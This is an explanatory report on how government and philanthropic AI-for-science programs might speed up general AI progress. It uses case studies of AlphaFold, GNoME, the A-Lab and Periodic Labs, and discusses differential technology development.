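# Capabilities spillover from government and philanthropic AI-for-science programs

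## What AI-for-science programs pay for and how they could speed up AI

AI for science is the use of AI to make or speed up discoveries in fields such as biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics. Governments and foundations fund it because they want new medicines, better materials and more accurate forecasts. Much of what they fund is also useful for AI R&D, the research and engineering that make AI systems more capable, including work on training methods, software and chips. A chemistry grant can therefore speed up AI progress. How often that happens, and whether a funder can steer it, depends a good deal on what the grant pays for.

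### What the money buys

AI helps some stages of scientific work more than others. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) distinguish four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. They start from a standard equation of growth theory, Ȧ = ω·A·S, in which the new knowledge produced per unit of time (Ȧ) equals the existing stock of knowledge (A) times the number of scientists (S) times a productivity term (ω). They then write ω as the product α·β·γ·δ, with one factor for each stage. Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the output, and a factor close to zero keeps output low even if the others are high. For example, slow testing limits the output of a laboratory that can design a thousand molecules a day but test only three a week.

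Public programs pay for data, models, agents, laboratories, computing and people. Of these, data is perhaps what companies are least likely to pay for themselves. Private firms rarely generate their own scientific datasets and rely on public ones, according to *AI for Science*, a newsletter essay from late 2025. Its author is a fellow at Renaissance Philanthropy, which helps carry out the British government's strategy, and so is not a neutral judge of public programs. As a partial exception, the essay mentions that Meta worked with two US national laboratories on Open Molecules 25, a very large collection of computed molecular properties. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, a set of recommendations to governments from soon after ChatGPT appeared, also asks for "knowledge bases" that map the connections between concepts drawn from many sources. The OECD expects no private company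 to build these on the scale that science needs.

A specialized scientific model is trained for one scientific task, such as predicting a protein's shape, and cannot do other work. For example, Google DeepMind's weather model, which the US National Hurricane Center used in 2025, predicted the track of Hurricane Melissa better than human forecasters did, but it cannot read a paper or write a program.

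A general research agent can do both. It is built on a language model and can read papers, form hypotheses, write code and analyze results in many fields, so it can contribute to every stage of research that doesn't require physical work. Agrawal and colleagues treat such systems as aids to human scientists because their model assumes that good judgment will stay hard for AI for roughly ten years. That assumption looks weaker the more of a project an agent can complete alone.

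For physical experiments, funders buy autonomous laboratories, where robots run the experiments and software uses each result to choose the next one. The remaining money goes to computing and people. The OECD points out that university researchers can seldom afford the best commercial cloud computing, which is the usual argument for public supercomputers. Fellowships and doctoral places train scientists to use AI, and in some programs they also train AI researchers.

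### Spillovers and additionality

In economics, a knowledge spillover occurs when other firms copy or learn from an innovation without paying the full cost of the research behind it. *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* (Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, 2019) calls such spillovers the central market failure that justifies public support for research. One spillover came from NASA, which developed ways of growing plants in space in the 1990s. Today's vertical farms, which raise crops such as lettuce indoors in stacked layers, build on that work (Dyevre, 2024).

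A capabilities spillover is a gain in general AI capability, or in the speed of AI R&D, caused by spending that had another purpose. If a ministry funds AI research to get better AI, the resulting gain is not a spillover.

Economists usually consider spillovers beneficial. Bloom and colleagues cite an estimate, from three decades of data on US firms, that research and development returns about 60% to society and about 15% to the firm that pays for it, and they treat the gap as a reason to subsidize research. People disagree about whether spillovers into AI capabilities are also beneficial. Someone who mainly wants faster growth and better medicine will see them as a bonus. Others fear that AI will become powerful before there has been enough progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. They see the same spillovers as a harm,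 possibly larger than the benefit the grant was meant to produce.

There is fairly good evidence that public research funding has benefits well outside the technical areas it targets. In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) studied grants from the US Department of Energy to small firms. They used the fact that only some states top up these grants to separate the effect of the money from the quality of the firms. They estimate that for every patent the recipients produced, others produced three more because of spillovers. About 60% of the spillovers stayed in the United States, and many arose in technical areas quite different from the ones the grants had targeted. The three-to-one ratio does not transfer to AI, where much of the important knowledge is in code, papers and people's expertise and is never patented. But the spread across technical areas makes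 it hard to assume that a grant for energy or biology will benefit only that field.

Case studies deserve more suspicion, because programs that produced nothing useful are rarely the subject of one. The most famous case study in this literature is Zvi Griliches's 1958 study of hybrid corn, which put the return on the average research dollar at 700% a year. Bloom and colleagues recall that Griliches himself compared this calculation to costing a successful oil well while leaving out the dry holes. Dyevre reports that many similarly regard the NASA and battery stories as cherry-picked. Studying AI for science through its best-known projects risks the same bias.

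Even a real spillover might have largely happened without the funder's money. Additionality is the share of a funded result that would not have happened without the funding. The UK government's *Additionality Guide*, written for regional development projects, defines it in nearly those words, and UKIB, Britain's state infrastructure bank, describes it as the impact of a deal minus whatever would have happened anyway. Analysts who follow the guide also correct for displacement, where a project grows at the expense of activity elsewhere, and for substitution, where a firm swaps one activity for a similar one to collect the subsidy. In AI, a grant may be used to hire an engineer away from another laboratory, or to pay a company for work already in its budget.

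In a fast-moving field, the effect of a grant is often just that a result arrives sooner. If a foundation pays for a research agent that a company would otherwise have built eight months later, the agent may speed up AI R&D considerably, but the grant is responsible only for making it available eight months earlier. Judging a grant therefore requires estimating both how much the funded result helps AI R&D and how much sooner it arrived because of the grant. Either estimate can be large when the other is near zero.

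### Five routes to faster AI, and one that leads away

A science grant can reach AI R&D in at least five ways.

1. The research tool may also work on AI. Much of AI R&D consists of reading papers, writing code, running experiments on computers and analyzing the results, so an agent that does these things for geneticists can do them for machine-learning engineers. The OECD recommended a tool of this kind when it urged governments to fund AutoML, software that automates the design of machine-learning models, to help scientists who lack AI expertise.

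2. The data and tasks may train general models. An automatically checkable task is a task whose result a program can score quickly, so that an AI can be trained or searched against the score: the model makes many attempts, the program marks them, and training strengthens whatever earned high marks. A grant for a library of theorems in a form that computers can check would give every AI company a stock of exercises with the marking included.

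3. The grant may add computing or improve chips. Scientific supercomputers now use many of the same processors as AI companies do, and AI that finds new materials or circuit layouts can feed into the next generation of processors. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025, for instance, includes AI for semiconductor research.

4. The people may move. A scientist who learns to train large models on a public fellowship has a skill that AI companies pay for. Gülen (2025), in *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science*, reports that the European Union has set aside €75 million to train AI researchers, and some of them may well end up in industry.

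5. The funded work may become a company. Investors can then put in far more than the original funder did, and the company will follow its customers, whoever they are. FutureHouse, a nonprofit in San Francisco, created the company Edison Scientific to sell the research agent that it had developed with charitable money.

The six purchases contribute unequally to these routes. A specialized model contributes almost nothing by the first route. A hurricane model, for example, cannot help anyone write training code, though the team that built it may still move to an AI company. A general research agent appears to be the most direct case. Agrawal and colleagues' equation suggests a further reason for this, though they do not make the argument themselves. In biology, slow experiments and slower clinical trials soon limit the benefit of generating ideas faster. In AI R&D, experiments are usually programs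 run on chips, so testing holds back the other stages less, at least until the chips run out.

Science can also draw people and computing power away from AI R&D. According to *AI for Science*, Liam Fedus, OpenAI's vice president for post-training (the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant), left to co-found a company that builds autonomous laboratories, and Kevin Weil stepped down as OpenAI's chief product officer to run its science projects. The essay also reports that autonomous laboratories in the United States received $1 billion in venture capital in 2025.

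This may not slow AI much. Weil stayed at the same company, and a start-up that trains AI to plan experiments may improve the AI along the way. Similarly, using processors to study molecules leaves fewer for training language models only while the supply of processors is fixed. Over several years, extra orders from science give manufacturers a reason to build more. Science programs probably slow AI most by drawing away scarce senior researchers, whose supply is harder to increase.

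### Differential technology development

Most funders of science do not ask whether they are speeding up AI. A funder has reason to ask this if it accepts differential technology development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He argued that bans are weak because somebody will probably develop any technology that is feasible and promises large profits, and for the worst technologies a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive and, to some extent, in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons, and defenses against tiny self-replicating machines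 should come before the machines. He called a development neutral for security if it helped attack and defense equally.

Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. He wrote that it has its own dangers, but that humanity will have to face those at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could help with all the other risks. On that reasoning, a capabilities spillover might be welcome. Sandberg repeats the argument in *Differential Technology Development* and describes it as still widely debated among people who work on AI safety. Sandberg is more cautious in applying the principle to AI, arguing that disaster would be likely if powerful AI came before a method of making it safe, so the safety methods should get the push. The principle alone does not settle which position is right, so a funder has to choose between them.

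Two decades later, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into policy advice. Its model was climate policy, in which governments restricted fossil fuels and also advanced solar and wind power until they could compete. The researchers' summary on the Effective Altruism Forum sorts technologies by how they affect a risk. Some increase it, while safety technologies reduce it by modifying the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does to a power station. Defensive technologies limit the damage without changing the risky technology, and substitutes deliver the same benefit with less risk. In these terms, alignment research aims at a safety technology, and a broad vaccine is a defensive technology against engineered viruses. The intended users include government research funders and philanthropic funders. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive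 innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), changed the name but kept the two practical requirements, that someone can foresee a technology's effects and that someone can change its timing. It concludes that both are "sometimes viable".

Foresight is the harder requirement here, and it is why a funder needs to know where spillovers go. Suppose a foundation that wants better vaccines has two proposals. One team will train a specialized model of viral proteins, and the other will build a general research agent and use it on vaccines first. Both grants would be labeled defensive technology. But if the agent also speeds up AI R&D, the second grant advances both the protective technology and a possibly dangerous one, and may not change which arrives first. The same applies to alignment funding. An agent that makes alignment research and AI R&D each 50% faster does not help alignment research get ahead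 of AI development, and it leaves everyone else less time to prepare.

Sandberg expects the whole approach to work worst for general purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and both good and bad. The chapter gives an example of failed foresight from the 1960s, when the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. His superiors saw no military value in the work, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber.

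Withholding money also has limits. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but the research continued with money from private donors and several states. Having many possible funders helps protective work, because, as Sandberg observes, a useful safety project needs only one willing funder, even if all the others misjudge it. Nielsen (2024) suggests that the larger remedy is for institutions and markets to reward safety-enhancing technology more than they do now. Grant-makers can fund protective projects before that happens, if they can tell which projects are still protective after accounting for side effects.

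### Who pays for what

Several large public funders announced plans within a few months of one another in 2025. In the United States, the White House issued an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which puts the Department of Energy and its national laboratories in charge of building scientific AI models and robotic laboratories. According to *AI for Science*, the order brought no meaningful money. The essay identifies perhaps one funded federal announcement in the field at that point, $100 million from the National Science Foundation for laboratories that researchers program remotely, and contrasts it with deep cuts to federal science overall. Britain published its own strategy, with £137 million in funding, a few days before the American order.

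The European Union's main AI-for-science program is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, a "virtual institute" that pools money, data and computing across existing institutions. The pilot has a budget of €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research program, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025). CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* reports that another €600 million from Horizon Europe is meant to secure scientists' access to "gigafactories", which are very large AI computing centers. It also mentions work on selecting and preparing scientific datasets. In June 2026, RAISE was still in its pilot phase and looking for academic advisers, according to *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026).

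RAISE openly funds AI research as well as science, through a separate "Science for AI" pillar. The European Commission's call for proposals, *Apply AI*, asks for a consortium of leading AI research institutions and gives technological sovereignty as the motive. Any general AI progress from that pillar is intended, so only the other half of RAISE, which uses AI in the service of science, can produce a capabilities spillover in the strict sense. Because both halves belong to one institute, it will be hard to tell afterwards which of them paid for what.

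China's "AI+" plan of 2025 makes science and technology one of six priority sectors. The translated text in *AI for Science* calls for large scientific models, open and shared datasets, and AI tools for industrial research in areas such as biomanufacturing, quantum technology and mobile networks. The central government sets targets, including 70% use of AI in each sector by 2027, and provinces and cities carry out the plan. Beijing's city government had published its own strategy in July 2025. The plan is a poor guide to actual spending, and *AI for Science* acknowledges that its picture of what Chinese laboratories are doing in this field is hazy.

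The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US biomedical charity, announced in 2024 that it would spend $500 million over ten years on AI in the life sciences. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy committed $148 million in 2022 to postdoctoral fellowships for scientists who want to use AI in their own fields. The fellowships don't pay for general models or chips, so anything they add to AI R&D will depend mostly on where the fellows work next.

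## Protein structure: AlphaFold and the public data behind it

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is probably the best-known specialized scientific model. Google paid to develop it, but public money had already funded much of its training data, as well as the test that showed how well it worked. The case therefore shows what a public dataset can lead to and how much of that reaches AI R&D.

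### The prediction problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids from DNA is easy, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years for a single protein. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that laboratories had determined the structures of around 100,000 distinct proteins, out of billions of known sequences. For more than 50 years researchers had tried to compute the shape from the sequence alone. Some simulated the physical forces between atoms, which takes too much computing even for medium-sized proteins.

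Others looked for clues in evolution. Two amino acids far apart in the chain can touch in the folded protein. A mutation in one may then spoil the fit unless the other changes too, so the two positions tend to change together across many species. Positions that change together are therefore probably close in space.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts from the same clue. The program searches public databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. Accuracy falls substantially when there are fewer than about 30 related sequences, and having more than about 100 adds little. If laboratories have solved the structures of a few related proteins, the program uses those as well.

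The neural network then works on two arrays of numbers. One has an entry for every position in every related sequence. The other, the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of positions in the protein itself, or 90,000 entries for a protein of 300 amino acids. Each entry holds information about how the two amino acids relate to each other.

A stack of 48 processing blocks, called Evoformer, updates both arrays. The blocks rely mainly on attention, the mechanism behind language models, in which a network computes how much weight each element should give to every other element. Each block passes information from the related sequences to the pairs and back. The pairs must be consistent with one another because they describe a single object. For any three amino acids i, j and k, the distances must satisfy the triangle inequality, d(i,k) ≤ d(i,j) + d(j,k), so if i is near j and j is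 near k, then i cannot be far from k. Evoformer does not enforce this inequality, but it updates each pair using the other two sides of the triangles the pair belongs to, so the network can learn consistent answers more easily.

Next, the structure module produces three-dimensional coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece with its own position and rotation, and starts with all the pieces at the same point. Repeated attention steps then move and rotate them. During these steps, the pieces can separate from their neighbors in the chain, which lets the network correct one region without moving everything attached to it.

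The whole network then runs again on its own output, which the team called recycling. Jumper and colleagues followed the process through 192 successive structures, one for each of the 48 blocks in each of four passes. Some predictions had the right shape after a few blocks, but the prediction for a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19 changed shape several times and needed nearly all the blocks.

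Finally, the network estimates its accuracy for each amino acid on a scale from 0 to 100. These scores correlate well with actual accuracy (r = 0.76), so a biologist can tell which parts of a prediction to trust. Biester, Zardecki and colleagues (2026), in *RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research*, describe scores above 90 as very high confidence and advise caution with low ones.

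The team trained the network to place atoms as close as possible to their known positions, measured relative to each amino acid in turn. To supplement the limited supply of known structures, they ran a trained network on about 350,000 sequences, kept its high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and experimental structures. Three quarters of the training examples in the final round were predictions.

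### AlphaFold 3 and other successors

AlphaFold 2 handled only proteins, but AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes replacing the Evoformer with a simpler module that relies much less on related sequences, and replacing the structure module with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. The diffusion model starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step until a structure remains.

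The change caused the model to sometimes produce false, neat-looking structure in regions that have no fixed shape, a familiar kind of problem in generative AI. To reduce this, the team added predictions from an earlier AlphaFold version to the training data, because that version represented such regions as long, loose loops.

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) found in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that predictions for most single proteins already agree with experiments about as closely as experimental error allows, which left little room for improvement. For complexes of several proteins, Elofsson (2025) found in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that AlphaFold 3 was slightly better than AlphaFold 2, but the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 made a very large number of attempts.

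Other groups have built comparable models. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* lists RoseTTAFold All-Atom, which came out a few months before AlphaFold 3, and the Boltz and Chai families, which followed soon after. This competition limits how much any one developer's decisions matter. Randolph pointed out in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that outside researchers had already reproduced and extended much of the work when DeepMind dissolved the team in 2026.

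### What public money supplied

The experimental structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a free archive that scientists founded in 1971 with seven structures. It now holds more than 250,000, from about 60,000 contributors. The US government has funded it continuously, and other countries run partner centers. The archive is cheap to run. Rutgers University's *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed* puts federal funding for the US center's core operations at $34.3 million from 2019 to 2023 and $49.4 million for the period through 2028.

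The experiments behind the structures cost far more. In *A new chapter for RCSB Protein Data Bank Molecule of the Month*, the US center put the replacement value of the archive above $23 billion in 2025, or about $100,000 for each of the 230,000 structures it held at the time. An older federal grant summary, copied on the website Grantome, gives nearly $14 billion for 137,000 structures, which is also about $100,000 each. Both totals therefore appear to be a standard price multiplied by the number of structures. They are a rough guide to what a company would have to spend to recreate the archive, not a measure of what governments actually spent or what the data were worth to AI.

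AlphaFold 2 also depended on public collections of protein sequences. One of these, the Big Fantastic Database, groups 2.2 billion sequences into 66 million families. When Jumper and colleagues removed both this database and another large collection of sequences from environmental samples, average accuracy fell by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale. Accuracy barely changed for most proteins but fell sharply for a few.

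Public money also paid for a fair test of prediction methods, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Organizers collect protein structures that laboratories have solved or are about to solve but have not published. Research groups predict the structures from the sequences, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. CASP has run every two years since the 1990s, and in fiscal 2023 it received $638,990 from the US National Institutes of Health, according to NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*.

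In the 2020 round, CASP14, AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's was 2.8. CASP's co-founder John Moult told Randolph that DeepMind chose the problem because both the world and DeepMind itself would be able to see clearly whether it had succeeded. CASP costs less than a million dollars a year, and it may have helped to attract DeepMind, one of the richest AI laboratories, to biology.

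Without the public data, AlphaFold would have been much less likely. Stephen Burley, who directs the data bank's US center, says the Nobel laureates behind AlphaFold acknowledged that their work could not have happened without the data bank. Burley has an interest in the matter, but research on RNA gives his claim some independent support. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that deep learning still does no better than older methods at predicting RNA structures. They think the most likely reason is that the data bank contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, though RNA may also be a harder problem. It is hard to imagine a company spending billions of dollars on experiments to fill a gap like that before it knew whether the model would work.

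### Which methods traveled

Many of AlphaFold's methods came from general AI. Attention came from language processing. The team also hid parts of the related sequences and trained the network to fill them in, much as Google had trained BERT, an early language model. Training a network on its own confident predictions came from image recognition, and recycling resembles earlier work in computer vision.

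AlphaFold 3 borrowed even more. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, a 2024 review of AI in structural biology, says that AlphaFold 3's structure module drops almost everything people had believed made AlphaFold 2 successful. For instance, Abramson and colleagues removed the special components that kept predictions consistent when a molecule was rotated, and used what they describe as a fairly standard diffusion approach.

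Whether language models gained anything from AlphaFold in return is harder to establish. The most original parts of AlphaFold 2 are the least promising candidates. Updating pairs by triangles works because distances in space obey the triangle inequality, which doesn't apply to words in a sentence. Recycling, in which a model repeatedly processes its own output, is more general, but the idea is older than AlphaFold, so its use in a language model may not have come from there. The history of AlphaFold 3 also suggests that general methods may replace those built for one science as the general methods improve. If so, a funder of specialized models should expect them to take more methods from the rest of AI than they contribute to it.

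AlphaFold did not need much computing either. One training run used 128 cores of Google's own AI chips for about 11 days. Even if the chips ran at full speed throughout, that is only a few percent of the computing OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. A project of that size gives chip makers little reason to build more chips.

The data could, in principle, help to train general models, because a program can automatically score a predicted structure against a known one in seconds. But the skill this teaches is specific to molecules. Practice at placing atoms seems much less likely to improve a model's programming than practice at proving theorems, which at least exercises step-by-step reasoning.

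### Where the people went

AlphaFold's most direct contribution to AI R&D came through its staff. In early 2026 John Jumper, who led the work and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, joined a Google group that was trying to improve the company's AI coding. Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher, joined the same group. In June Jumper announced that he was moving to Anthropic, and Adler and their colleague Alexander Pritzel followed. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, which summarizes reporting by the *Financial Times*, reports that almost a quarter of the original papers' full-time DeepMind authors have left the company. Most of the others have new projects, some on Google's Gemini language models and some on enzymes, nuclear fusion or genomics.

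How much these moves sped up AI depends on what the researchers would have done otherwise. Jumper took over the AlphaFold team only six months after finishing a doctorate (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Without the project, Jumper might have stayed in academic chemistry, in which case AlphaFold gave general AI a senior researcher. But the project also kept a group of strong machine-learning researchers working on proteins for years. Some of them would probably have moved to language models sooner otherwise, so AlphaFold may have slowed general AI a little before it helped.

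The careers of other famous researchers on the AlphaFold 2 paper are weaker evidence. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs Google DeepMind with Gemini as the main priority, and Oriol Vinyals is leaving to help start a new company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Both were prominent in general AI before AlphaFold, so it had little to do with their present jobs. Hassabis, who shared the prize with Jumper, stepped down as chief executive in the same reshuffle but still leads Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of AlphaFold. Isomorphic works with Novartis and Eli Lilly and employs some of the former team. Its customers want drugs, so it has good reason to stay with biology.

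A team that began at Meta has moved further from general AI. Its researchers built the ESM models, which process protein sequences much as a language model processes text. After Meta closed the project, several of them founded the company EvolutionaryScale to continue it. In 2025 the team joined Biohub, the biomedical research organization funded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg. The researchers could still return to an AI company, as Jumper's example shows, but for now a charity is paying people with experience of training large models to work on biology rather than AI R&D.

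### How little specialized models spill over

The claim that specialized models have almost no effect on AI R&D is strongest when it concerns the models themselves. AlphaFold, like the hurricane model, can't help write training code, and making it more accurate doesn't change that.

Critics of the claim can reply that success in one science attracts money and talent to broader systems. There is good evidence that it attracts talent, but the evidence concerns only a few people, and AlphaFold's success was not the only reason they moved. Fortune (2026) describes engineers in London who were unhappy that power had shifted to California, though Google disputes that it did.

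The evidence that AlphaFold led to more investment in general AI is weaker. DeepMind followed AlphaFold with more specialized models, such as GNoME for materials, and only later built general research agents such as Co-Scientist. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its science work, told the *Financial Times* that the strategy of pursuing one grand challenge at a time had "evolved", and the company now also builds Gemini systems meant to automate parts of research. AlphaFold's success may have made that work easier to approve. But DeepMind was also competing with OpenAI and Anthropic to build better agents, and it would have had that reason to invest in Gemini even if AlphaFold had failed.

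Agents also call specialized models as tools. In the Virtual Lab, a system from Stanford University, language-model agents used AlphaFold and ESM to design small antibody-like proteins that bind to the virus that causes COVID-19. So this part of the reply is correct, but it does not show a capabilities spillover, because access to AlphaFold makes an agent better at biology but not at programming. Any help to AI R&D would have to be indirect, for example if drug companies paid more for the agent and its developer spent the extra revenue on training the next one.

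## Materials: GNoME, the A-Lab and companies building autonomous laboratories

DeepMind trained its materials model, GNoME, on government-funded data, as it had AlphaFold, but GNoME led to work closer to general AI. One GNoME researcher also worked on the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at a US national laboratory that tried to make predicted materials. In 2025 he left Google to co-found Periodic Labs, which trains large language models on the results of its own experiments.

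### How GNoME searches for crystals

Batteries, solar panels and computer chips rely on inorganic crystals, in which atoms repeat in a regular pattern. Most crystals that a chemist could propose would break down into other compounds. To find the stable ones, physicists calculate a crystal's energy with density functional theory (DFT), which approximates the quantum mechanics of its electrons. DFT calculations are accurate enough to be useful, but they are slow.

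The Materials Project, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, has run such calculations in bulk since 2011 and publishes the results for free. The US Department of Energy funds most of it, and more than 600,000 researchers use it. According to Berkeley Lab (2026), the project runs its calculations at the laboratory's public supercomputing center, checks them against experiments, and publishes datasets already formatted for machine learning, which saves users months of preparation.

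GNoME started from a 2018 copy of this database, and Google paid for the work that followed. The search runs in rounds. A program first generates candidate crystals, either by swapping elements in known crystals or by taking a chemical formula and trying random arrangements of its atoms. A neural network then estimates each candidate's energy. It treats the crystal as a graph, with atoms as points and links between neighboring atoms. The network updates each atom's description several times using those of its neighbors, then combines the results into one energy. This is far faster than DFT, so the network can quickly discard most candidates.

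DFT then checks the promising ones, and the results are added to the training data for the next round. Graphcore Research's *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery* describes this as active learning, in which the model helps choose which data to collect next. The network's errors shrank as the training set grew, even on randomly generated crystals unlike the ones it had learned from. LabIndex, an unsigned catalog of AI research, puts the accuracy of the network's predictions at 80%, up from 50% for earlier methods.

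### What the 2.2 million crystals are

Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, announced 2.2 million new crystals, of which 380,000 were stable. A crystal is stable in this sense if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The test is the sign of

ΔE = E(crystal) − min Σ xᵢEᵢ

where every E is an energy per atom, xᵢ is the share of the atoms that go into competing compound i, and the minimum covers all mixtures with the right composition. A negative ΔE means that the crystal beats every competitor on the list.

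Whether a crystal counts as stable therefore depends on which compounds it is compared with. Aykol (2024), in slides for the chip industry, describes the larger figure, 2.2 million, as crystals that are stable with respect to the Materials Project. The 380,000 are those that remain stable when the new crystals are also compared with one another. Suppose crystal X has an energy 0.02 electronvolts per atom below the lowest-energy mixture of Materials Project compounds, so it counts toward the 2.2 million. If GNoME then finds two more crystals whose mixture is 0.03 electronvolts per atom below the old one, X is 0.01 above the new mixture and no longer counts toward the 380,000.

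The increase in known stable crystals is the better measure of what GNoME found. LabIndex reports that the number rose from about 48,000 to about 421,000. But these stability calculations, which use density functional theory (DFT), apply to a perfect crystal at absolute zero. They don't show how to make a material or whether it would be useful. Laboratories have made 736 of the crystals, but independently of GNoME's predictions. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the published list in 2024 and found scant evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

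Public data probably mattered less to GNoME than to AlphaFold. The Materials Project consists mostly of calculations, and Google had the computers to run its own, as it did in GNoME's later rounds. Recreating the Protein Data Bank would have taken decades of laboratory work. The Materials Project gave the team a clean starting set and a benchmark, which brought the result forward, perhaps by a year or two. But many of its entries start from crystals that experimenters measured over the past century, and those measurements would have been much harder to replace.

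### The A-Lab and its correction

Computers can now propose materials far faster than chemists can make them. Researchers at Berkeley built the A-Lab to close this gap, as Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) explain in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. It was mainly a public project, since 14 of the paper's 16 authors worked at Berkeley and the other two, Ekin Dogus Cubuk and Amil Merchant, worked at Google DeepMind.

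The team chose 58 target compounds that calculations from the Materials Project and DeepMind predicted to be stable. For each one, software trained on published recipes suggested which powders to mix and how hot to heat them. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and placed it in an X-ray diffractometer. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on their structure, so the pattern of peaks helps identify which compounds are present. A machine-learning program used the pattern to estimate how much of the target the powder contained. If the yield was poor, another program chose a new recipe based on which compounds had formed instead.

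According to the original abstract, reproduced on the literature site QxMD, the A-Lab made 41 novel compounds in 17 days of continuous operation. A group of chemists that included Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London disputed this in a 2024 article in *PRX Energy*, arguing that the laboratory had made no new materials. One of their main objections concerned disorder. The calculations had predicted crystals in which each element has its own fixed positions, but in many real crystals two similar elements share positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions can have very similar X-ray patterns, and the disordered one was often a known compound.

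In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues conceded part of this. They wrote that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and they changed the text. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalyzed the other 40 X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. Counting only those 36 and dropping the removed compound from the targets lowers the success rate from 71% (41 of 58) to 63% (36 of 57). The journal has replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the title, but the Energy Department's record still has *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

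The A-Lab is good evidence that robots can make predicted compounds quickly, but not that they can discover materials. The robots and furnaces worked, but it was hard to identify what they had made, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to train an AI on such results.

The public sector's role in this history is easy to overlook. *Top OpenAI, Google Brain researchers set off a $300M VC frenzy*, a press report on the founding of Periodic Labs, describes the A-Lab as a Google research project and repeats the figure of 41 novel compounds.

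### Periodic Labs

Cubuk founded Periodic with Liam Fedus, OpenAI's former head of post-training, who had helped create ChatGPT. Fedus studied physics and later co-invented the Switch Transformer at Google, a language-model design that reaches a trillion parameters by using only part of the network for each word. The two had known each other for almost ten years, according to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), a Chinese report on a podcast interview with Fedus. He recalls noticing that GNoME used active learning but no language model, and they agreed that active learning and language models should be combined with a real laboratory.

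Investors including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia's investment arm, Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt put $300 million into Periodic at its launch in September 2025. Schmidt's stake is a private investment, separate from the charitable fellowships he funds. Forge, a platform for trading shares in private companies, lists another $750 million investment in June 2026, at a valuation of $7.5 billion. Periodic also has an agreement with the US Energy Department under the Genesis Mission, but venture capital financed the company.

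General AI was probably more important than any materials grant. A year before the launch, Cubuk had been cautious about AI for materials discovery, according to Latitude Media. During that year, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, language models got better at mathematics, physics and code, and laboratory robots improved. Public money helped with some of the robotics, but companies paid for nearly all of the progress in language models.

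### Experiments as a training reward

Language models have improved fastest at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. In the interview, Fedus contrasts this with the older method of training on human preferences, which mostly teaches a model style and intent and is a weak guide to correctness. Materials science has no equivalent of a program's test suite. The published literature is a poor substitute because two groups may get different results from the same experiment, papers leave out important details, and researchers rarely publish failures.

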